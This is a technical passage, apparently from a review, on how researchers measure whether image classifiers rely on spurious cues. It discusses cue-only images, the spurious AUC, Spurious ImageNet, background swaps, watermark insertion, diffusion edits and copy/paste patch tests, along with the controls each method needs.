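One could also make a cue-only image by taking a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder and hiding the bird. Neuhaus and colleagues give several reasons against this. To hide only the bird, someone must trace its outline, which is expensive for thousands of photographs. The hole is also shaped like a hummingbird, so a classifier may still recognise the bird from its silhouette. Covering the bird with a rectangle removes the silhouette but can hide much of the photograph, including parts of the feeder.

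Adding noise to the bird either leaves it recognisable, as in Singla and Feizi's tests on ducks, or creates a patch unlike anything in the training data. An unedited photograph of an empty feeder avoids both problems, and a classifier might receive such a picture in use.

A more recent alternative is inpainting, in which a program replaces the object with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. *Corner Cases* (2025) uses inpainted images without the core object to judge how strongly each ImageNet class depends on its background. The classes it selects as highly spurious include "snorkel", "gondola", "volleyball" and "canoe". Inpainting leaves no obvious hole and keeps the rest of the photograph the same, so the images before and after can be compared. But the program has to generate what was behind the object, and it may leave traces such as a shadow or a reflection.

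Unedited photographs don't allow that comparison. A failure on them is therefore strong evidence that something other than a hummingbird triggers the class, but weaker evidence that the feeder is the trigger. Neuhaus and colleagues in fact describe the "hummingbird" cue in their dataset as "bird feeder/red flowers".

### The spurious AUC

To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues measure how well the predicted probability of a class separates photographs of the class object from cue-only images. They use the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of separation. Here it equals the probability that a random test photograph of the class gets a higher score for that class than a random cue-only image:

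$$\text{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_k(x_i) > p_k(z_j)\,\big]$$

The $x_i$ are the $n$ test photographs of class $k$, the $z_j$ are the $m$ cue-only images, and $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$. The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds, 0 if it doesn't, and one half if there is a tie. For each class, ImageNet has 50 validation photographs and Spurious ImageNet has 75 cue-only images, which gives 3,750 comparisons.

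Suppose three photographs of hummingbirds score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for "hummingbird", and two photographs of empty feeders score 0.6 and 0.1. The hummingbird photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A classifier that doesn't depend on the cue should get an AUC of 1, and one that cannot separate the two groups gets 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier usually scores photographs of the cue alone higher than photographs of the object.

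Neuhaus and colleagues average the AUC over the 100 classes. Some of their results, from 2022 and 2023, are below. All these classifiers choose among ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes, and some were also trained on a larger dataset.

| Classifier | Additional training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean spurious AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | None | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet101 | None | 82.8% | 0.748 |
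| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet50 | None | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L with CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k | 88.6% | 0.921 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | JFT-300M | 86.1% | 0.924 |

More accurate classifiers tend to have a higher AUC, but the relationship is loose. The ordinary ResNet50 is less accurate than ConvNeXt-L without additional data, yet its AUC is 0.048 higher. Neither transformers nor convolutional networks have a clear advantage, since both types appear near the top of the table. ViT-B and BEiT-L are transformers, while ConvNeXt-L and EfficientNet-B5 are convolutional networks, which apply small pattern detectors across the whole image.

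Additional data helps more consistently. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B's score from 0.850 to 0.917 and ConvNeXt-L's from 0.803 to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags, so a network can learn to tell them apart from the class object. But the much larger LAION-2B, a set of captioned web images, did not produce a better score than ImageNet-21k did.

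The averages also hide large differences between classes. Even after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the AUC for classes such as "flagpole", "bakery", "wing" and "pole" could be as low as 0.5. For the robust ResNet50, it was 0.332 for "bookshop", 0.279 for "flagpole" and 0.246 for "Band Aid". The flagpole figure means that a photograph of a flag without a pole got a higher "flagpole" score than a photograph from the flagpole class in 72% of comparisons.

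### Later models

These scores cover no models released after 2023. *SpurLens* (2025) tests newer models on the same 100 classes, but with its own cues. The models are multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. GPT-4 proposes 32 possible cues for each class, and the researchers compare how well a model recognises the object with and without each cue. For the tench, a freshwater fish, reeds were the most influential cue for both Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. The gap in recognition was 22.0 percentage points for Llama 3.2 and 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

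This result resembles the recall gap in Plumb and colleagues' experiments with tennis rackets. It shows that reeds help a model detect a tench, but not that they make it detect one that isn't there. *SpurLens* tests for these false detections separately, using 5,000 images sampled for each class from the other 99 classes. Neither result can be compared with a spurious AUC, because the cues and the photographs differ.

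### Why a high AUC can hide errors

The spurious AUC compares the score of one class across different photographs, whereas a classifier chooses its answer by comparing the scores of different classes for the same photograph. The AUC can therefore be perfect even if the classifier gets every cue-only image wrong, as the first of three invented classifiers shows.

| Classifier | "Hummingbird" score with a bird | "Hummingbird" score with only a feeder | AUC | Feeders called "hummingbird" |
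|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.95 | Always 0.80 | 1 | 100% |
| B | Always 0.95 | Always 0.02 | 1 | 0% |
| C | 0.95 for 70%, 0.05 for 30% | Always 0.20, with a rival at 0.60 | 0.70 | 0% |

Classifier A gives every photograph of a hummingbird a higher "hummingbird" score than every photograph of an empty feeder, so its AUC is 1. But it still gives the empty feeders a "hummingbird" probability of 0.80, which leaves at most 0.20 for any other class, so it labels every empty feeder "hummingbird". The feeder is therefore as harmful as it can be under the definition of harm used here.

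Classifier C, by contrast, never mistakes an empty feeder for a hummingbird, but it misses 30% of the hummingbirds and scores them lower than the feeders. The AUC therefore falls when a classifier fails to recognise the object, even if it doesn't depend on the cue. This probably explains part of the robust ResNet50's low score, since that classifier misclassifies 42.6% of ordinary validation photographs.

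A real example of the first problem is "quill", whose spurious feature is handwritten text. The ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k has a high AUC of 0.93 for this class, but it predicts "quill" for most of the 75 photographs that show handwriting without a quill. Neuhaus and colleagues give the share as 71% in their text and 76% in the photo caption, which would be 53 or 57 images. With either figure, the handwriting is plainly harmful in this set. The classifier is only slightly less confident about handwriting alone than about handwriting with a quill.

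Such a difference in confidence might still be useful. For classifier A, a program that discards answers below 0.90 would reject every empty feeder and keep every hummingbird. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Spurious ImageNet in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an image doesn't belong to any class the classifier knows. The researchers used features from a ResNet50, treated the dataset's 100 classes as known, and tried to reject the cue-only images.

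The simplest method rejects an image if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the photographs of real class objects, the method also accepted 74.1% of the cue-only images, compared with 34.8% of images from three unrelated datasets, including one of house numbers. A confidence threshold is therefore a poor defence against these cues, although part of the difference may be because house numbers look less like ImageNet photographs in general.

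Zohrabi and colleagues compared twelve methods, including their own, which measures how far an image's internal features are from the averages of several groups of training photographs. When each method kept 95% of the real objects, theirs accepted 58.0% of the cue-only images, and the best of the twelve still accepted 52.6%. The classifier's confidence was a worse guide than a high AUC might suggest.

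### The puck

"Puck" is a worse case than "quill". Neuhaus and colleagues report that this class has an AUC of 0.69 and that the classifier labels all of its cue-only images "puck". These images show ice hockey players and the boards around the rink, but no puck. In the training photographs, the puck is tiny or out of sight, and the players and boards take up most of the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier never learned the object and recognises only the game.

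If the classifier fails to recognise a puck away from the ice, the spurious features have replaced the class object, which did not happen with the hummingbird. Kang and colleagues' token-removal experiments also suggest this, since "puck" had one of the highest indices. A direct test would use photographs of a puck on a table or in someone's hand, because cue-only images can show that an ice hockey scene is enough to produce the answer "puck" but not whether the classifier recognises a puck elsewhere.

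The AUC is especially hard to interpret for such a class because it is defined on the assumption that the test photographs show the class object. Neuhaus and colleagues note that the puck is often not visible in ImageNet's test photographs after the usual cropping, and that the same happens with "balance beam". The AUC for "puck" then largely compares one set of ice hockey scenes with another, and even a classifier that recognized every visible puck could not separate the two sets well.

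### Images chosen because classifiers fail on them

Spurious ImageNet includes a photograph only if at least two of the four classifiers misclassified it. A classifier's error rate on the dataset therefore should not be taken as its error rate on all photographs that show the cue but not the object.

Suppose that a classifier answers "hummingbird" for 5% of photographs of empty feeders. It would misclassify 500 out of 10,000 such photographs. If researchers pick 75 photographs from those 500, the classifier will fail on every photograph in the dataset, although its true error rate is 5%. Requiring errors from two classifiers out of four is a milder filter, but it also inflates the error rate. Sorting by $\alpha$ inflates it further because it favours photographs in which the cue is unusually strong. Both steps also lower the AUC because they select cue-only images with high scores for the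 class.

The filter may also distort comparisons between classifiers, because it guarantees that the photographs are difficult for the four networks used to select them, and perhaps makes them difficult for similar networks. ConvNeXt-B was one of the four, and a version of it trained only on ImageNet-1k has a mean AUC of 0.802. ViT-B wasn't, and it scores 0.850 even though it is less accurate on ImageNet (81.1% against 84.4%). But the selection can't explain every low score, since ResNet101 wasn't among the four either and scores only 0.748.

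Although the photographs were chosen using four networks, the results are still evidence that harmful features exist and carry over from one classifier to another. VOLO-D5 was not one of those four and is the most accurate of the classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1k, yet its mean AUC is well below 1. It should have done much better if the cues affected only the four networks.

Neuhaus and colleagues also ran a small test on photographs chosen without using the classifiers' predictions or $\alpha$. They collected ten photographs each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, buildings or canals without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles. The robust ResNet50 classified 6 of the 10 feeders as "hummingbird", 8 of the 10 buildings or canals as "gondola" and 7 of the 10 flags as "flagpole". The average probabilities it assigned to these classes were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.70.

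These results show that the errors are not just a product of the filter. But ten photographs give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Even if they were a random sample, 6 errors out of 10 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. The check also covers only three cues, all among the paper's main examples, and only the robust classifier, which has the lowest mean AUC of those tested. It therefore doesn't estimate the rate for the other 97 cues or for a more accurate network.

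### Disagreement between classifiers

Zohrabi and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the images in Spurious ImageNet as "consistently misclassified". MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, ran four classifiers on the photographs for six classes and found that many did not mislead all four. For example, one classifier labelled some of the "hummingbird" photographs "sulphur butterfly". The table gives the share of the 75 photographs for each class that each classifier assigned to that class. Versions 1 and 2 of the ResNet50 have the same design but different trained weights.

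| Class | ResNet50, version 1 | ResNet50, version 2 | Robust ResNet50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 60% | 37% | 93% | 33% |
| Freight car | 73% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
| Fireboat | 67% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Gondola | 49% | 73% | 99% | 51% |
| Flagpole | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Koala | 48% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

Some disagreement was inevitable because the dataset required errors from only two classifiers. These rates are still more useful than the AUC for judging harm, since they measure how often the cue produces the class prediction. Flags are a severe problem for all four networks, while the feeders and red flowers cause errors in ViT-B about a third as often as in the robust ResNet50. Changing only the trained weights of the ResNet50 reduced the "hummingbird" errors from 60% to 37% but raised the "gondola" errors from 49% to 73%. So whether a cue is harmful in a particular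 photograph can depend on the training run as well as the network's design.

The table also gives an idea of how much the filter inflates the error rates. MaungMaung and colleagues appear to have used the same robust ResNet50 as Neuhaus and colleagues. It gave the wrong answer for 93% of the filtered "hummingbird" photographs, compared with 60% of the unfiltered ones. The rates were 99% and 80% for "gondola", and 100% and 70% for "flagpole". In total, the model made 21 errors on the 30 unfiltered photographs, but would have made about 29 at the filtered rates. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, though part of it may be due to differences in content, such as the red flowers among the filtered "hummingbird" photographs.

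### Generated cue-only images

Searching millions of photographs for cue-only images is slow, so MaungMaung and colleagues generated new ones with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text. For each of the six classes, they picked six photographs from Spurious ImageNet that misled all four of their classifiers. They then adapted Stable Diffusion to these photographs using DreamBooth, a method that links a handful of pictures to a made-up name. A prompt such as "a photo of a [name] flower" then produces new pictures of similar flowers.

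A modified version of DreamBooth generated 75 images for each class, and none were discarded. In this version, the text encoder is trained along with the image generator. The loss also has an added term, based on the robust classifier's internal features, that is meant to separate misleading images from harmless ones. On average over the six classes, the four classifiers predicted the class for 88% of the generated images, compared with 69% of the real photographs. All four labeled every generated gondola scene "gondola".

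The improvement seems to come mainly from training the text-reading part, which raised the figure from 69% with unmodified DreamBooth to 91%. Adding the new loss term then gave 84% at a weight of 0.5, 94% at 0.8 and 88% at 1. Only one of the three weights improved on 91%, which is weak evidence that the term helps.

The generated images are even less suitable for estimating how often classifiers fail in practice, because MaungMaung and colleagues made them from photographs that had misled all four classifiers and then tested the same four on them. The images also look less natural. When ten people rated a mixture of real and generated images, on average 46% gave the real ones the highest rating and 20% gave it to the generated ones. The researchers inspected the generated images by hand and found artefacts in some, but they don't report whether the generator added the class object to any.

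Generated images reveal more about what makes a cue work, because one can change a single thing at a time. MaungMaung and colleagues prompted an image generator to place the "hummingbird" flower on a beach, on Mount Fuji, in a garden and in a market. When the new setting was clearly visible, the four classifiers no longer agreed, and some images misled only one of them or none. The images that still misled all four had blurred backgrounds. This fits the idea that a cue has to outscore whatever else is in the picture, although the researchers suspect that how they adapted the generator may also have contributed.

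Colour also mattered. A classifier labelled a red flower "hummingbird" but gave a different label when the researchers recoloured the same flower. It also labelled a red bird feeder "hummingbird", but not a backpack to which they had transferred the flower's appearance. So few images are only a demonstration, but they suggest that the classifier responds to a combination of colour and shape, and that "flower" or "feeder" is too broad a name for the cue.

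## Testing by inserting the cue into images of other classes

A photograph of an empty feeder also shows other things, such as red flowers, so if the classifier wrongly answers "hummingbird", the feeder may not be the cause. An insertion test checks this by adding a feeder to a photograph of something else, such as a bee, and comparing the classifier's answers before and after. If the edit adds only the feeder and the answer changes to "hummingbird", the feeder caused the change. The share of photographs for which the answer changes this way estimates the probability of sufficiency (PS).

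The test is also more demanding, because the photograph already shows an object that the classifier recognises. In the invented classifier described earlier, a feeder worth 8 points was enough to produce the prediction "hummingbird" by itself, but not when a bee was also present. A switch in the prediction shows that the cue can override a visible object. If the prediction doesn't switch, the cue was too weak to override this particular object, but it may still be harmful when nothing competes with it.

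### The tag on horse photographs

The best-known insertion test comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a small copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, which nobody noticed when setting up the benchmark.

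The researchers compared a neural network pretrained on ImageNet with an older type of classifier, which summarises the edges and textures in an image as a list of numbers called a Fisher vector. The two did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks photographs with the object above those without, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. But heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the tag when there was one, while the network relied on the horse and rider. Relying on a cue like the tag is called "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, was reading its questioners' faces.

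Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, so the tag was necessary for that detection. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier detected a horse, so the tag was also sufficient in that image. Erasing the tag didn't change the neural network's answer, so the network didn't need the tag, but adding one to a picture of a car might still mislead it.

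The car image shows that adding the tag can make the detector output "horse", but one image can't show how often this works. The test was also easier than it looks. The Fisher vector classifier consists of 20 separate yes-or-no detectors, so "horse" didn't have to outscore "car". The researchers had also placed the car on a meadow, where one might expect a horse. The meadow alone was not enough, because the horse detector output "no" before they added the tag, but it may have brought the score close to the threshold. A car in a multi-storey car park would have been a stricter test.

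### The watermark and "carton"

In ImageNet, Chinese watermarks affect classifiers' predictions of the class "carton". In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) introduced ImageNet-W, a test set that adds a watermark to ImageNet photographs of every class. They object to the assumption in earlier work that a dataset contains only one shortcut, since real photographs have many cues, from background to texture. An insertion test suits such photographs because it can examine one cue while leaving the others in place.

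Watermarks suit this test unusually well. Those in the training photographs were added digitally, so a tester can reproduce them almost exactly, which is not possible with a feeder. Transparent text also hides very little of the original object and contains no part of a cardboard box.

However, the result depends on which errors the tester counts. Suppose that adding a watermark makes a classifier get 30 more of 100 photographs wrong, but it labels only 12 of those 30 "carton". Accuracy falls by 30 points, while the watermark is sufficient for "carton" in 12% of the photographs. The other 18 errors may occur because the text disturbs the image, or because the watermark is also a cue for other classes. The second explanation is plausible because *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes besides "carton", and that all the networks studied are sensitive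 to them. A tester who counts only "carton" predictions would therefore underestimate the harm, and accuracy alone wouldn't show which class the watermark favours.

Researchers can also plant a watermark on purpose. *SwordBench* (2026) adapts Li and colleagues' overlay to ten classes, including tractor, goldfish and church, and writes each class's name across that class's training photographs. Because the researchers know which cue they planted, they can check whether a test detects it. The choice of text matters because one of the models in *SwordBench*, CLIP, learned from captioned images and may be able to read. If CLIP labels a goldfish "church" because that word is written across the photograph, the cause could be the word's meaning as well as its link with churches in the training photographs.

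### Moving objects to other backgrounds

A background such as a lake or a forest fills most of a photograph, so a tester can't paste it in as a small patch. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) instead cut objects out along their outlines and placed them on backgrounds from other photographs. They removed the original object from each background by covering it with repeated copies of a strip of the surrounding scene. The objects came from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, formed by grouping some of ImageNet's classes.

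The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet50 networks, one trained only on the nine broad classes and the other on ImageNet-1k. Random guessing would give 11%.

| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
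| Background without the object | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The last row gives the results of a test on cue-only images, which show the background without the object. The network trained on nine classes classified 43.6% of them correctly. The size of the covered area may have helped, because it indicates how big the object was. A network trained only on objects against black, with no real backgrounds, still classified about 23% of such images correctly.

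The background had much less influence when it competed with an object. The same network misclassified 24.4% of images that showed an object on a background from a random class. Even if it had assigned all of those misclassified images to the background's class, that would be little more than half the rate at which it predicted the background's class from the background alone.

Xiao and colleagues measure the effect of the background as the difference between the second and third rows, which is 6.0 percentage points for the ImageNet-1k network and 14.3 for the other. They don't use the original photographs as the baseline because cutting and pasting lowers accuracy by itself. The ImageNet-1k network lost 13.9 points when its objects were moved to another background of the same class, more than twice what it then lost when the background's class changed too. Someone who compared only the first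 and third rows would have attributed the whole drop of 19.9 points to the change in the background's class.

It is unclear why the ImageNet-1k network depended less on backgrounds. Having to tell many similar breeds and species apart may make a network rely more on the animal, but when Xiao and colleagues divided the nine classes into 144, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. Training on more photographs made no noticeable difference.

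### The worst background for each object

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is their most quoted result. They tried many backgrounds on each object and counted the object if any of them worked, so the figure is not the rate at which a wrong background misleads the classifier. If each background had an independent 1% chance of working, trying 200 per object would give at least one success for $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, of the objects.

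Backgrounds differ in how likely they are to change the classifier's answer. Most insect backgrounds rarely produced the answer "insect" for other objects, but the most effective one did so for 52% of them. For a particular cue, this kind of figure is more informative than the worst case over all backgrounds because it measures how often the same background overrides different objects. It is the closest the study comes to measuring a rate of harm.

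Xiao and colleagues also estimate that classifiers trained on the original photographs need the background to classify about 35% of ordinary images correctly, while few backgrounds cause a misclassification. Relying on the background is therefore mostly benign on such photographs under the sufficiency standard, for the same reason that people were a benign cue for tennis rackets. The 35% is probably too high, because the researchers pasted each object onto a random background and counted any failure as evidence that the object alone was not enough, although the pasting itself may have caused some failures.

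### Object size and position

The background's influence on the prediction should depend on how much of the object is visible. *Corner Cases* tests this by shrinking ImageNet objects to three sizes and placing them in the centre or the top right corner. The background is either the object's own, with the gap filled by an inpainting program, or a random one that also has its object removed. The figures below are for ConvNeXt-Base, which classifies 85.9% of unedited photographs correctly.

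| Share of the picture | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |

A random background lowers accuracy much more when the object is small. For an object in the centre, the drop is 12 percentage points when it fills a quarter of the picture and 39 points when it fills a sixteenth. Objects in ImageNet photographs fill about half of the picture on average, so the smallest size is also unusual compared with the classifier's training images.

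*Corner Cases* concludes that classifiers rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre, but these figures only weakly support the claim about position. Moving an object to the corner lowers accuracy on both kinds of background. A random background lowers accuracy less in the corner than in the centre for the smallest objects (35 points instead of 39), by the same amount for the middle size, and more only for the biggest objects (16 points instead of 12).

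Position matters more when the background is a strong cue. In a second version of the experiment, the objects were mostly dogs, and the backgrounds came from classes that the classifier could often recognise without the object, such as "snorkel" and "gondola". When the object filled a quarter of the picture, changing the background caused a drop of 38 points if the object was in the centre and 63 points if it was in the corner.

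In both versions, the researchers measured how often the classifier's answer changed from right to wrong, but not how often it changed to the background's class. The experiment is therefore good evidence that surroundings mislead the classifier more easily when the object is small, but it doesn't measure how often any cue makes the classifier predict the class associated with that cue.

### Editing with a diffusion model

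A pasted object can look out of place, so Neuhaus and colleagues let a diffusion model add the cue. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at every step. One can guide the result by nudging each step in a chosen direction:

$$g = 0.1\,g_c - 0.35\,g_d + 0.05\,g_a$$

The three terms on the right have different purposes:

- $g_c$ is the direction that most increases the probability of the target class, such as "freight car", according to the robust ResNet50.
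- $g_d$ is the direction that most increases the difference from the original photograph, summed over all pixels. Its minus sign keeps the edited picture close to the original.
- $g_a$ is the direction that most increases $\alpha$, the cue's contribution to the target class's logit. For "freight car", the cue is graffiti.

The program scales all three to the same length, so the weights show their relative influence. Staying close to the original has by far the largest weight, and the class has twice the weight of the cue. Because the classifier was not trained on noisy pictures, at each step the program gives it the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture.

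The edits added graffiti for "freight car", a water jet for "fireboat", a flag without a pole for "flagpole" and a label for "hard disc". In each case, the robust classifier switched to the target class with high confidence. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the edits introduced only the spurious feature, for example graffiti without any part of a freight car. They take this as further confirmation that the four cues are harmful.

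These examples are weaker evidence than the photographs of empty feeders. The classifier whose answer changes also guides the edit, and $g_c$ raises the target class's probability in whatever way works, so a switch is almost guaranteed if the program is allowed to change the image enough. The visible graffiti is more informative than the switch, because it suggests that adding graffiti was an easy way to cause it. But $g_a$ was also pushing the edit towards graffiti. If the same edits appeared without $g_a$, they would be better evidence that adding graffiti is the easiest way to make the classifier answer "freight car".

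A further check would be to test the edited images on classifiers that weren't used to create them. If an ordinary ConvNeXt also predicted "freight car", the result would be very unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the robust ResNet50. A selection of successful edits also can't establish a success rate. Measuring one would require fixing the amount of editing in advance, applying it to a random sample of photographs and reporting both successes and failures.

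### Natural patches

Pasted patches can also test explanations of a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier mistakes tandem bicycles for tricycles when there are children in the picture, perhaps because it associates children with tricycles. If that explanation is right, pasting different photographs of children into pictures of tandems should often change the answer to "tricycle". Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for such explanations. They used patches from ordinary photographs because computer-generated ones may affect the classifier through patterns people don't notice, rather than through what people see in them.

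Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes was paired with the five classes that the classifier most often confused it with, which gave 5,000 pairs. For each pair, a program searched a large collection of photographs for patches that might make the classifier mistake images of one class for the other, the target class. It inserted each of 300 candidates at random positions in 50 photographs and kept the ten that most increased the classifier's confidence in the target class.

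Of the resulting 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded on at least half of the photographs. To calculate the success rate, the researchers subtracted the share of photographs that the classifier had already assigned to the target class before the edit, a useful precaution when classes are easy to confuse. For example, successful patches showing cats changed the classifier's label for envelopes to "carton", and ones showing children changed its label for tandem bicycles to "tricycle".

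The 6.9% figure comes from the ten best of 300 promising candidates, so it doesn't measure how often an arbitrary patch misleads the classifier. The selection may also have favoured patches that happened to work on those 50 photographs, and testing on new photographs would show how much of their success carries over. On the other hand, the researchers had excluded every patch for which the classifier, given the patch alone, ranked the target class among its ten most likely answers. This rule removes patches that show the target object, but also the most harmful cues, such as a photograph of an empty feeder that the classifier already calls "hummingbird".

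The remaining patches are cues that don't produce the class by themselves but can do so when the picture already resembles it. A cat alone doesn't make the classifier predict "carton", but a cat with an envelope may. The 6.9% is therefore a poor measure of how often harmful features occur.

### The comparison with patches of the target class

Casper and colleagues also ran a control with patches cut from the centre of target-class photographs, which would usually show the object. After the same degree of selection, 10.4% of these patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs they were inserted into, so even a piece of the real object usually fails to change the classifier's answer.

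The best cues succeeded 6.9% of the time, about two thirds as often as patches from the target class (10.4%). The low rate is therefore not good evidence that a classifier rarely relies on such cues. Pasting is a weak way to introduce anything into a picture, probably because the original object usually remains in view and the patch shows only part of what belongs to the other class.

Patches almost never worked reliably between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related classes, such as "street sign" and "fire engine". Only one of the 1,000 patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs. Computer-generated patches usually reached that rate, so the classifier could be misled, but not easily with an ordinary piece of a photograph.

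The natural patches may have failed because the classifier has no strong cues for the traffic classes, or because its cues are too weak to outweigh a clearly visible coat. The search may also have missed suitable patches, partly because it excluded those that looked most like the target class to the classifier. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the limitation may lie either in their search or in pasted patches generally. A control with pieces of real street signs and fire engines would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If those had failed too, the result would be stronger evidence of a problem with pasting than of missing or weak cues.

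The same experiment looks much more alarming under a looser criterion. For 87 of the 100 pairs of clothing and traffic classes, at least one patch changed the classifier's prediction for at least one photograph. But with ten patches and 50 photographs, each pair had 500 chances to meet this criterion. One success in 500 may be due to an unusual photograph, so it doesn't support a general explanation such as "this pattern makes the classifier predict 'street sign'".

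### When a successful patch is not a spurious feature

A patch can change the classifier's prediction without being a spurious feature in the sense used here, which requires the cue to appear often with the class object. Casper and colleagues think some of their patches work because of biases in the training photographs, such as an association between children and tricycles. Others seem to work because the classifier represents different things in the same way. For example, black and white birds produced "killer whale", parallel lines produced "spatula", and red or orange cars produced "fiddler crab".

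Birds presumably don't appear in many photographs of killer whales, so the classifier more likely recognises killer whales partly by their black and white markings, which are a core feature, and responds to similar markings on a bird. This is still an error, but it comes from a crude representation of the object rather than an association with its surroundings, so removing birds from the training photographs wouldn't help.

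The insertion test gives the same result in both cases, so a tester also has to look at the training photographs. If the cue is common in the target class and rare elsewhere, the classifier has probably learned to associate the cue with the class. If the cue hardly appears in the target class, the classifier is probably responding to a resemblance between the cue and something in that class.

### What else an edit changes

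An insertion test supports a causal claim only if the edit changes nothing else that matters, and pasting usually changes several things. A patch has edges, and its lighting and sharpness may not match the rest of the picture. How an object is cut out can matter more than where it is placed. In *Corner Cases*, ConvNeXt-Base recognised 67.4% of objects on random backgrounds when they were pasted as rectangles filling a quarter of the picture, but only 42.9% when they were cut out along their outlines. *Corner Cases* attributes the difference to poor outlines for small and thin objects such as insects. The rectangles also kept a little of the original background around each object, which may have helped.

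The editing method can itself be a cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the images. They had made photographs square by repeating the pixels along the border, which in aeroplane photographs usually produced a plain blue strip of sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Someone testing this network with a pasted object might accidentally add a smooth blue border and wrongly conclude that the object caused the network to predict "aeroplane".

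A patch can also cover part of the original object. In the invented classifier, an image of a bee scores 7 for "bee", and adding a feeder raises "hummingbird" by 8 points, from −2 to 6, so the answer stays "bee". If the patch also hides one of the bee's wings and lowers "bee" to 5, the answer changes to "hummingbird". The feeder contributed to that change, but its 8 points wouldn't have been enough with the bee in full view. Placing the patch beside the bee avoids the problem. If there is no room, the tester can at least record both scores and check whether "hummingbird" rose above the original 7.

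An editing program, like an image generator, may add features of the class object. Xiao and colleagues decided against inpainting because a program might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. A person should therefore inspect the edited pictures, preferably without knowing the classifier's predictions, and discard any that show part of the class object.

### Controls for an insertion test

The experiments above suggest four controls, though no single experiment uses all four. One is a neutral patch with the same size, shape and position as the cue, which shows how much of the effect comes from adding edges and covering the object. A plain grey square is easy to make but lacks texture, so it may disturb the picture less than a feeder does. For the similar task of placing cut-out objects on neutral backgrounds, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random noise in which coarse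 patterns are stronger than fine ones. For a feeder, a piece of an unrelated photograph would be better still. If a red letter box changes the answer as often as a red feeder does, the classifier is probably responding to the colour.

Another control is a patch showing the real class object, as in Casper and colleagues' comparison. If a hummingbird of the same size doesn't change the prediction from "bee" to "hummingbird", we can't expect a feeder to. The results for the three patches have to be interpreted together.

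| Feeder patch | Neutral patch | Hummingbird patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | No switch | Switches | The feeder can override the object in the photograph |
| Switches | Switches | Switches | The edit itself causes the switch, or the photograph was already close to "hummingbird" |
| No switch | No switch | Switches | The feeder is too weak against this object, but may still be harmful without a rival |
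| No switch | No switch | No switch | The test can't detect the cue at this size or position |

For a collection of photographs, the tester would compare how often each insertion changes the label. Suppose the label changes to "hummingbird" in 29% of 200 bee photographs when the tester inserts a feeder, 3% with a neutral patch and 60% with a hummingbird. If every photograph that switches with the neutral patch also switches with the feeder, the feeder itself accounts for the change in 26% of the photographs, or 52. That is a serious effect for a patch without a bird in it, given that inserting a hummingbird changes the label in only 60%.

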